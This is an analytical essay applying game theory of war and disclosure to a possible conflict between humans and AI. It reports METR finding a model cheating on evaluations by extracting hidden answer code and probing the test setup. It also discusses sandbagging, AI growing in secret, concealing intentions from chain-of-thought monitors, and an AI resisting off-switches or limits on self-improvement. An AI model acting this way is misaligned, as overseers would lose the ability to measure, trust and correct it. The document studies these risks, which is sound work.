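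In *Article Review 145*, a review of the article, the naval strategist Holmes (2020) points out that a state can reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. A navy might show that it can hit ships accurately at a certain distance while keeping the technical details of its missiles and sensors secret. That would give it most of the political benefit with a small e. Holmes also notes that secrecy can itself reduce military effectiveness, since crews who never practice with a weapon in realistic conditions may not use it well in a war.

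A display of weapons can mislead observers about a side's strength. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck in plain view, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more formidable, but Holmes, following the strategist Edward Luttwak, considers the American technology far superior. An observer who judged by appearances would have drawn the wrong conclusion. To be certain which technology was better, the observer would have needed the kind of access that makes e large.

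### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms control agreements have the same problem. A state that promises not to build a weapon may have to let its opponent check, and inspectors will inevitably see other things too. In an example from *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a state has to reveal where its military bases are to prove that it has not deployed a certain weapon there. Its opponent could then target those bases in a later war.

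In the model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), B can arm itself, and A can respond with war or by arming too. Both would be better off with an agreement in which B does not arm and A offers B better terms. For the agreement to hold, A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B will not try it. What A learns must also not improve its position so much that it would rather break the agreement and use the information.

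These requirements can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agreement gives A 0.55 of the disputed prize. If A fought instead, it would have an even chance of winning the whole prize but would suffer damage worth 0.1. A will therefore keep the agreement as long as inspections raise its chance of winning by no more than 0.15. A must also inspect at least four bases to have a good enough chance of catching B to deter it from cheating. If each inspection raises A's chance of winning by 0.03, four raise it by 0.12 and the agreement can hold. If each raises it by 0.04, four raise it by 0.16. Fewer than four inspections would then fail to deter cheating, and four or more would give A reason to attack, so no number of inspections works.

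Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany was still weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these would reveal little beyond compliance.

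Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq. They argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam could also have had the separate motive of keeping Iran unsure whether Iraq had weapons. If they are right, the obstruction gave American officials little reason to think Iraq was hiding weapons, because Iraq would have obstructed the inspectors even if it had none.

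The theory concerns long-term agreements about arming rather than a single crisis, but it shows that the exposure loss can occur in practice. An article in War on the Rocks applies the theory to agreements between states about AI, where the access needed to check compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

If B stays silent only because A would misuse what it learned, B could offer to disclose its information if A first commits not to misuse it. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls this conditional disclosure. (AGIs are AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level.) In his example, one side has two pieces of private information: its military strength θ, which determines its chance p(θ) of winning a war, and a secret technology v. It reveals both only if the other side has committed not to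 use its knowledge of v to cause harm. The two sides then settle the dispute by a costless lottery, which the disclosing side wins with probability p(θ).

If the side could prove θ without revealing v, it would not need the condition. The strongest types would disclose their strength, the next strongest would then disclose theirs to avoid being mistaken for weaker types, and so on down the line, a process called unraveling. Clifton notes that limiting disclosure to θ may be difficult.

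*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2023) illustrates the problem with a game adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, works through the algebra. In the game, A makes B an offer. The numbers here are only illustrative. War costs each side 0.1. A strong B would win a war 60 percent of the time and a weak B 30 percent, and A believes there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong. A therefore offers 0.2, which only a weak B accepts, so the risk of war is 20 percent.

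B also has a weak point in one of two places. If A raided the right place, B would lose another 0.1 and A would benefit. A would lose more by raiding the wrong place than it would gain by raiding the right one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. But inspectors who measured B's strength would also find the weak point. If a strong B let them in, A would offer it 0.5 and then raid the weak point, leaving B with 0.4. A strong B can get 0.5 by staying silent and fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

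Now suppose B discloses only if A has committed to a particular division for each level of strength and to leaving the weak point alone. Both agreements below prevent war.

| Arrangement | Risk of war | A's expected share | B's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 20% | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| B discloses and gets its chance of winning | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| B discloses and gets only its value for war | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

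The second row shows the agreement from the earlier version of the paper. It prevents every war, but A does worse under it than with no disclosure. In the third row, A again takes the whole gain. Conditional disclosure can solve the exposure problem without settling how the two sides share the savings from avoiding war.

### How the commitments work

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players who can disclose conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium, meaning one whose outcome nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Each player chooses a commitment device, which is a rule that fixes in advance what the player will reveal and do. The rule can depend on the other player's device. In the equilibrium, each device does the following:

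- If the other device is the agreed one, it reveals the player's private information and carries out the agreed settlement.
- If the other device is anything else, it reveals nothing to that player and punishes them.

If a player departs from the agreement, the other punishes them by holding them to the lowest payoff it can force on them while keeping its own information secret. Any settlement that gives each player at least this payoff can be an equilibrium. In the example, B could punish A by rejecting every offer, and A would then expect 0.54 from war. The agreement that gives A only 0.64 is therefore an equilibrium, though A would prefer the game without disclosure. A weak B gains by claiming to be strong only if A believes the claim, and the settlement depends on what B has proved.

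This takes much more than the ability to prove things. Each player must be able to read the other's device and be certain that it will control what the other player does. The devices must also be able to carry out a punishment that hurts the player imposing it. Otherwise, B would be disclosing in return for a promise that A might break.

The devices' decisions can also become circular if each depends on the other's. The theorem avoids this by having each device check whether the other is the exact one agreed on, but it would then punish a differently written device that behaved the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that simulates the other player's program and cooperates if that program would cooperate with it. To stop the simulations from going on forever, the program cooperates without checking further with a small probability ε. A cheater can exploit this,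 but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of the largest payoff.

When AI systems read each other's programs, they may expose secrets that the programs' owners want to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the systems could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other in full and report only what the systems had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. They describe this as an ideal standard, since neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough or able to make the necessary commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also notes that having to reveal commitment strategies or source code may be impractical.

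Even with a perfect box, the players would have to choose the same agreement. If A's device accepted only a division that gives A 0.74 on average, and B's accepted only one that gives A 0.64, each player would treat the other as a cheat. Neither would disclose anything, and both would carry out their punishments.

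## Why fully informed opponents can still fight

Two opponents can know everything about each other's strength and resolve and still fight if they lack commitment devices like those DiGiovanni and Clifton describe. Without them, a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep accepting its current share.

### Attacking a rival before it grows

Fearon's model of preventive war repeats his one-round game forever. In a version restated for a rising AI, humans and the AI divide a prize worth 1 in every round. The AI demands a share, and humans accept or fight. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. A share in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same share now, where δ is between 0 and 1. All the prizes together are worth 1 / (1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9.

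The AI would win a war with probability q1 in the first round and with a higher probability, q2, in every later round. War costs humans k, measured in units of one round's prize. Both sides know all these numbers.

From the second round on, the AI demands the most that humans will accept without fighting, which is q2 + k(1 − δ). In the first round, humans therefore compare two values:

War now = (1 − q1) / (1 − δ) − k

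Peace, at best = 1 + δ[1 − q2 − k(1 − δ)] / (1 − δ)

The 1 at the start of the second line is the whole of the first prize, the most the AI can give up before it grows. War now is worth more when

δq2 − q1 > k(1 − δ)²

Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.7, δ is 0.9 and war costs humans 2, a fifth of everything in dispute. The left-hand side is 0.43 and the right-hand side is 0.02, so humans attack. War is worth 6 to them, while peace is worth at most 1.9, because even if they kept the whole first prize, they would keep only a tenth of each later one.

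Humans attack unless war would cost them at least 7, or 70 percent of the total stake. The formula would put this threshold at 43, but it holds only while the AI's later demand is no larger than the whole prize, which here means a cost of 3 or less. Above that, the AI takes everything from the second round on, so peace is worth 1 to humans and war is worth 8 − k, where k is their cost of war.

If war costs the AI 1, it expects only 1 from fighting in the first round. A permanent division that gave humans 0.7 of every prize would be worth 7 to them and 3 to the AI, so both would prefer it to war. But from the second round on, the AI could get 0.9 of each prize instead of 0.3, and nothing would stop it from demanding that much.

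Neither side has any secrets in this model, so inspections would not help. Humans attack because they correctly foresee how strong the AI will be, even if they never expect it to attack them. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. Humans could avoid that peace if they could commit to fighting in the second round rather than accepting less, but by then fighting would be the worse choice, and the AI would know it.

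The result holds even if the AI doesn't make all the demands. Powell derived a more general condition by asking how much the rising side could credibly promise. Even if humans set the terms from the second round on, the AI would insist on at least the 6 it could then expect from war. That leaves humans 4, worth 3.6 in the first round. With the first prize, they get 4.6, still less than the 6 they expect from attacking.

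Russia faced a similar problem before 1914. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany that they would not use Russia's growing power too aggressively in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He does not think Germany's fear of Russian growth was the war's only cause, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's action against Serbia.

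### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift during a crisis if whoever attacks first is more likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a peace, neither can trust the other. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate later.

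Let p_f be humanity's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if the AI does. Neither side wants to attack if humanity's share x satisfies

p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B

This range is narrower than the ordinary bargaining range, and it disappears if p_f − p_s exceeds the combined costs of war. Suppose again that war costs humanity 0.2 and the AI 0.1.

| Humanity's chance if it attacks first | Humanity's chance if the AI attacks first | Shares for humanity that neither side would attack to change |
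|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | None |

In the last row, both sides would still prefer a settlement that gives humanity a share of 0.55 to a war that they began at the same moment, even one that humanity had a 0.6 chance of winning. But each side could expect more from a surprise attack than from the settlement. Humanity could expect 0.6 instead of 0.55, and the AI could expect 0.5 instead of 0.45.

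This problem arises only if attacking first improves the odds of winning. If it only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war narrows but does not disappear. New weapons may also make total victory or defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, which can make cautious opponents less willing to fight.

Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often closes the bargaining range. European leaders in 1914 thought the advantage was very large, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that summer. He thought it more plausible that the advantage aggravates other problems. For instance, when the range is narrow, a few costly signals may commit both sides to war.

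Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another case of shifting power. A side that keeps negotiating gives up its chance to strike first and gives that chance to its opponent. Its position may therefore worsen suddenly, even though neither side has gained any weapons.

### Wars that secrets do not explain

Powell argued that private information explains some wars badly, particularly long ones, though he did not deny that it matters. A government and rebels may misjudge each other at first, but after a few years of fighting they usually know a good deal about each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

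Powell's other example is Britain's decision to fight Hitler. He finds that as Britain learned more about what Hitler wanted, it became less willing to give it to him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not "see any way of accommodating him". In the standard models, by contrast, a fully informed government always prefers to concede whatever its opponent would otherwise fight for, because it then keeps the resources that war would have destroyed. If private information had caused the war, Britain should have been willing to satisfy Hitler but offered too little because it misjudged his demands.

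Powell accepts that Hitler could have misjudged Britain's willingness to fight, since it had backed down over Czechoslovakia, and that this could explain the events of 1939. He thinks it less easily explains Germany's plans for an all-out air offensive and invasion in the summer of 1940, when Britain was already fighting.

The commitment problem can explain why a war starts, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that no existing version of the theory explained how fighting removes the problem, unless one side is destroyed. They take from Blainey the requirement that a theory of why wars start should also explain how they end. Fearon's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the winner decides everything from then on. If both sides survive a civil war, their relative power may keep shifting, and it is unclear why they could keep an agreement then if they couldn't before.

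### Fast growth and deals that shift power

Goldstein expects conflict between humans and AI to involve unusually large and fast shifts in power. He gives three reasons. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and developers have a financial incentive to use more. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. And AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems, so each advance speeds up the next. Rapid change also leaves the declining side less time to find allies, build up its strength or negotiate.

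Predictable improvement is a good reason to expect AI to become stronger, but bargaining can often cope with steady change. The danger in Fearon's model comes from jumps in the chance of winning a war, and a sudden improvement on a test need not cause such a jump. Humans may also use some AI systems to defend themselves against others. AI systems that improve their successors are a better reason for concern, because they could leave less time for any settlement.

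Goldstein adds that the most important disputes may be about power itself. Humans might want to forbid an AI from improving itself, or insist on an off-switch. The AI would have reason to resist both, because improving itself would help it achieve its goals and being turned off would stop it from pursuing them. Any concession would change the odds in a later conflict. Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

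Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because letting an AI improve itself even a little makes it stronger. But a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, shows that opponents can avoid war over things that affect future power if each concession shifts power only slightly. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war equals the share of resources it already holds, the harm of war to humans equals the value of all the resources for one round, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The AI can then take another 1% of the total resources each round without provoking a war. If humans begin with half, they hold only a tenth after 40 rounds. Their expected payoff from war is then zero, so the AI can take the rest.

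An off-switch is harder to divide into small steps. If it works, accepting it could reduce an AI's chance of winning a war from substantial to almost zero. Powell calculates that, for patient opponents, a sudden shift in the chance of winning makes war certain only if the shift is at least d / (1 − d), where d is the fraction of resources that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth, the switch would have to change the AI's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, which a reliable switch could easily do. Humans and the AI might still make the shift more gradual by adding switches to one data center at a time.

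### Ways to reduce the motive for preventive war

Slower growth in the AI's power can prevent the war, but it doesn't protect humans from the loss they feared. In the earlier example, where war costs humans 2, they would tolerate a rise in the AI's chance of winning from 0.2 to about 0.24 in a single round. With the largest increase humans would tolerate each round, the AI could reach 0.7 in eight rounds without a war. It would have to leave humans almost the whole prize until then, but afterward they would keep only a tenth.

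The rising side could also compensate its opponent. A larger share now may not be enough, since in the example even the whole first prize fails to prevent the attack. Giving up some sources of its new strength can work better, because this limits what it can demand later. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and Fearon interprets this practice in the same way. An AI would have good reason to limit itself, since it could expect about 4 from peace if it kept its chance of winning at 0.24, compared with 1 from an immediate war.

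Transferring strength as compensation works only if the side receiving it can be sure that the transfer is real. A state that hands over a province no longer has it, but an AI could hand over a data center and keep a copy of the software, or retain knowledge that lets it rebuild what it gave up. If the AI gave up too much, it would become the one to fear its opponent's future demands.

Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the ability of AI systems to improve each other. A cap addresses the cause directly, but a rising AI's promise to respect one is no more credible than its promise to accept a fixed share. Humans would have to be able to enforce the cap while they were still stronger. They would also have to stop training stronger systems themselves. The model treats humanity as a single player that could choose to stop, but in practice rival companies and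 governments may each want to continue.

### Commitments that clash

Better ways to make binding promises would solve many of these problems, but each side might then bind itself to a settlement the other has ruled out. Clifton points out that this can happen because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

Suppose the deals in the bargaining range give humanity between 0.4 and 0.7, and each side can make a modest or a bold commitment. The table lists humanity's payoff first and the AI's second.

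| | AI makes a modest commitment | AI makes a bold commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity makes a modest commitment | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Humanity makes a bold commitment | 0.65, 0.35 | War: 0.40, 0.30 |

Either side does better to commit boldly if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will be modest. If both put that chance at one half, both commit boldly and go to war. This can happen even if each side knows the other's strength and costs exactly, because neither knows what commitment the other has made or will make.

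Clifton therefore warns that making AI systems better at commitment could increase the risk of conflict. He suggests that the systems add a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining that begins if their first commitments clash. This could prevent some wars, but both sides would have to accept the same fallback beforehand. Each might also demand more in the first round if it expected the second to prevent a war.

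### Proof of future growth

Disclosure affects preventive war differently from how it affects crises in which B hides its present strength or resolve. Suppose humans don't know whether the AI's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.2 or rise to 0.7. As before, δ is 0.9 and war costs humans 2 and the AI 1. War now is worth 6 to humans. Peace is worth at most 6.4 to them if the AI has stopped growing stronger, and at most 1.9 if it hasn't. Peace is therefore possible only if humans think the chance that the AI is still growing stronger is below about 9 percent.

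Suppose the AI knows whether it has reached a plateau or is still growing, and can prove it. An AI that has reached a plateau gains by proving it, because it no longer has to concede extra to humans to calm their fears. Humans therefore infer that an AI offering no proof is still growing, and they attack it.

| Chance of growth, as humans see it | Risk of war without proof | Risk of war with proof |
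|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

When humans are only slightly worried, they would not attack if they could not tell whether an AI was still growing, so the possibility of proof creates a risk of war. When they are more worried, they would attack even an AI that had stopped growing unless it could prove that it had stopped. At either level of worry, a growing AI is in danger once other AIs can prove that they have stopped.

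Such proof would be hard to provide. Inspectors can test what a system does today, but its future strength also depends on research and decisions that haven't happened yet. If new abilities appear as unpredictably as Goldstein expects, the AI itself may not know whether it has reached a plateau.

It also matters whether the AI can choose not to grow more powerful. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come from military investments, which governments choose to make. In their model, peace prevails if the other side can see these investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters states from making them. If a state can hide its investments, it may arm in secret, so its opponent may attack on suspicion, which is the danger already raised by the Iraq war.

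The same reasoning applies to an AI that can choose whether to improve itself. In the example, it gets 4 if it stays at its present strength, but only 1 if humans attack because they see it preparing to grow. If it could hide its growth until the second round, it could get as much as 8.5. Early and reliable disclosure would remove the temptation to grow in secret, and humans would then have no reason to attack on suspicion. But if the growth will happen whatever the AI chooses, for instance because a developer is already training a stronger version, the threat of attack cannot prevent it, and humans only learn from disclosure that they have little time left.

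## Would an AI that disclosed its capabilities be less likely to fight humans?

Proof of strength or resolve can prevent a war that secrets would have caused, but proof of future growth can give humans a reason to attack. The case for thinking that disclosure would make war less likely overall rests on five claims:

1. Secrets would be a major cause of a war between humans and an AI.
2. The AI knows its own capabilities and can prove them.
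3. Humans would draw roughly the same odds of victory from the proof as the AI does.
4. Giving the proof would not change those odds.
5. Disclosure would not make another cause of war worse.

Any of these could fail, and recent tests of AI systems give particular reason to doubt that an AI could prove what it can do.

### How powerful the AI would have to be

Disclosure matters mainly for AI systems in the middle range of power that Goldstein assumes, which could probably carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks and chemical or biological terrorism. If an AI is far weaker or far stronger, keeping its exact strength secret makes little difference.

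Suppose again that war would cost humanity 0.2 of the disputed resources and the AI 0.1. If humans know that they would win at least 95 percent of the time, they also know that the AI would accept any terms, because it would lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain. Humans would likewise have to accept any terms if they knew that they would win at most 5 percent of the time. But suppose humans' chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, and only the AI knows the true figure. If humans make the demand, the earlier formula for hidden strength gives a two in three risk of war. Proof of the true figure could remove that risk.

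Current systems are probably below this range. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, chose to test the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rather than its alignment (how well its goals match what humans want). Its reason was that it thought limited capability did more than alignment to keep current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. Tests of these models are therefore useful here mainly as evidence of how well humans could measure a stronger model's capabilities.

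### How much of the uncertainty would be secret

Goldstein thinks that humans and an AI would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. States often fight opponents they have fought before, with weapons that armies have used many times, but no one has fought a war against an AI. Such a war might be mainly a struggle for information or control of large parts of the internet, and biological and chemical weapons might not harm the AI. An AI would also make decisions far faster than humans, with effects that are hard to predict.

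An AI's strategies come from training, not from rules that developers write by hand, and humans have little insight into how those strategies work. An AI that behaves predictably in tests may also do something surprising in a new setting.

But most of these are reasons why nobody could predict the outcome well, and two sides that are equally ignorant can still make a deal. In the earlier example with hidden strength, only B knows the odds, and the risk of war is 60 percent. If B doesn't know them either, A is as uncertain as before, but both sides put A's chance of winning at the average, 0.55. With a war cost of 0.1, B then expects 0.35 from fighting, so A demands 0.65 and B accepts, which avoids war.

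Goldstein acknowledges that the difficulty might affect both sides in the same way and so lead them to agree. But he argues that they may analyze the same evidence differently, and disclosure would not remove that reason for disagreement.

Disclosure can help only if the AI knows something important that humans don't. It might have found flaws in the software that runs power grids, or have copies of itself running where humans haven't found them. It would also know more than humans about its own plans. Such secrets are plausible, but they may not be the main danger. The textbook The AI Safety Book lists uncertainty about a rival's capabilities and intentions, shifts in power, and prizes that cannot be divided as possible causes of conflict, without ranking them. In Quek's experiments, private information made no significant difference while power was shifting, so secrets might add little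 to the risk if the AI's power were also growing quickly.

### Why an AI might be able to prove more than a state

Clifton points out that an AI, unlike a government, could let its opponent inspect a copy of it until the opponent was satisfied. If the AI had an explicit utility function, a formula for how much it values each outcome, it might be able to prove how much it prefers peace to war. An AI whose workings were hard to read could instead design a more transparent successor.

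Clifton also gives reasons why AI systems might fail to do any of this. Designing a transparent successor could take so much time and effort that an AI would fall behind its rivals. AI systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can build such a successor or understand an opponent's inner workings. In that case, early systems might be little better than humans at proving their claims.

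The third barrier could remain no matter how capable the systems became. What a very complex system would fight for might depend on too many factors to describe briefly. The only way to find out would then be to simulate its choices in many situations, which would take a lot of resources, and even then it might be hard to verify that the simulated system was the real one.

Clifton is mostly concerned with AI systems that deal with each other. Humans would be at a disadvantage as inspectors because they cannot yet read a copy of an AI well enough to know what it would do. They can still test the copy on the same task hundreds of times to see how often it succeeds, whereas a government cannot rerun a war to find out how often it would win.

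It is also unclear how well an AI would know its own strength. Goldstein suggests that an AI aware of its situation would know its capabilities. But he also expects AIs to gain new abilities suddenly and behave unpredictably, which should make an AI's predictions about itself less reliable too. Even an AI that understood itself perfectly would not know its chance of winning unless it also knew how strong humans were.

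### What tests of current systems have shown

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that a test may reveal little about what a model can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. But METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal how METR would test its final one.

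The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. When METR leaves the cheating out, the upper limit is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

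METR usually counts cheating as failure. That makes sense if a company wants software built to its instructions, but less sense for estimating who would win a war, since an opponent that breaks into a computer system has succeeded whether or not the rules allowed it. The highest figure, which counts cheating as success, isn't a good guide to the odds either, because a trick that defeats one badly designed test may be useless elsewhere.

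AI models' capabilities can be hard to measure even when the models don't cheat. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limits.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes the results for tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans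 at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgment would presumably matter in a war, and humans can't score it automatically.

### Proving a minimum but not a maximum

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to get higher scores, but a model could also do badly on purpose. Researchers call this sandbagging, and they have gotten language models to do it in some experiments. Sandbagging is easier for a model that recognizes when humans are testing it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

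Tests are therefore better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model passes a difficult test without cheating, it must be at least that capable. If it fails, it may lack the ability or be hiding it, or the testers may have set the task badly.

B can prevent some wars by proving only that it has at least a certain strength. When B's strength is hidden, only the stronger types of B refuse A's demand, so only they need to prove anything. A strong AI that wanted to avoid such a war could prevent it by demonstrating what it could do.

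Preventive war is different because, to avert it, an AI would have to convince humans that it could not do more than it had shown and would not soon learn to. No number of failed tests can establish this while the AI could be sandbagging, or failing on purpose. The same problem arises if the AI prefers to hide its strength and surprise its opponent, as a strong side sometimes does in Slantchev's model, because it could seem weak just by failing tests.

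### What proof of capability leaves hidden

An AI could disclose all its capabilities and still keep its resolve secret. In the earlier example, hidden resolve alone creates a 37.5 percent risk of war.

It may still be more valuable for an AI to disclose its strength than its resolve. Fey and Ramsay found that a suitable procedure can always avoid war when only resolve is hidden, but not always when strength is hidden. If an AI proved its strength, a mediator would have a way to prevent war, provided that both sides agreed to mediation.

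Resolve is harder to prove because it depends on what an AI would do when the losses were real. Testers can observe its choices in a simulated crisis, but an AI that recognizes the simulation loses nothing by acting boldly. Resolve also depends on the AI's goals, including its attitude toward its opponent. Clifton warns that training could produce spite, a willingness to accept losses to harm someone else. This could happen if developers repeatedly selected the systems that did best relative to their opponents, because a system could then get selected by harming its opponent as well as by improving its own results.

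Fearon's model can show what spite would do to the bargaining range. Suppose the AI counts every unit humans receive as a loss of s units to itself. It then accepts a settlement that gives humans x if

(1 − x) − s × x > (1 − p − c_B) − s × (p − c_A)

which rearranges to

x < p + (c_B − s × c_A) / (1 + s)

If humans have a 0.6 chance of winning, and war costs them 0.2 and the AI 0.1, an AI without spite will let them keep up to 0.7. If its spite, s, is 0.5, that limit falls to 0.6, and if s is 1, it falls to 0.55. Humans still insist on at least 0.4, so a peaceful settlement exists unless the AI cares only about harming them. But the narrower range makes a mistaken demand more likely to start a war, and humans could not tell how narrow the range is from the AI's test scores in software engineering.

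Evidence about goals is also easier to misread. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An AI with harmless goals would then look the same as one hiding dangerous goals, just as Germany could not tell a sincere Russian warning from a bluff in 1914.

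One possible way around this is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, and credited OpenAI with not training the model against it. Such training could have taught the model to conceal its intentions. This kind of disclosure works only as long as the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is trying to do.

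### Disclosure by the developer

In the argument so far, the AI decides what to disclose, as a government would. In practice, the company that develops an AI decides most of what outsiders learn about it, which changes what humans can infer from silence. If strong AIs could prove their strength and an AI chose not to, humans would have some reason to think it was weak. If its developer made the choice, the silence would reflect the company's interests and not necessarily the AI's.

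Developers have their own reasons to withhold information. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the report. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

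METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

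The data included test scores for three internal models that were better than any public model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when these models are included. An outside government that tested every public system could therefore still underestimate the strongest AI it might face.

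OpenAI has published more of its own measurements and argues that the law should require AI companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement. With such a law, a company would gain less by staying silent. Outsiders would still have to check the reports, since a company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation.

A developer can also reveal things that its AI would rather hide, which helps if humans are worried about deception. But disclosure by the developer is not evidence that the AI itself is willing to disclose anything, and it may stop once the AI is powerful enough to resist its developer.

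### Whether humans would draw the same odds from the proof

Even accurate test results wouldn't directly show who would win a conflict between humans and an AI. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of questions an AI answers correctly into its chance of winning.

Time horizons are easier to interpret than percentages, but they raise the same problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that took two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since equal proportional increases in horizon don't reflect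 equal gains in ability, they are unlikely to reflect equal gains in the chance of winning a war.

The tests also leave out the opponent. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real work. None of the tasks involved other autonomous agents, and METR acknowledged that competing with such agents would probably make the tasks harder. Very few tasks punished mistakes. In war, the opponent tries to make the other side fail, and some mistakes are fatal.

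AI performance on real work can differ greatly from benchmark results. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own in only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Both findings may be correct, since they cover different work, but it isn't clear which would better predict performance in a conflict.

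Human experts already disagree about what these results mean. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies to the alarm that followed METR's chart in May 2026 that the chart covers only software tasks and requires success only half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on such benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. If people who share a language and a scientific tradition can't agree, an AI that analyzes evidence differently may disagree with them even more.

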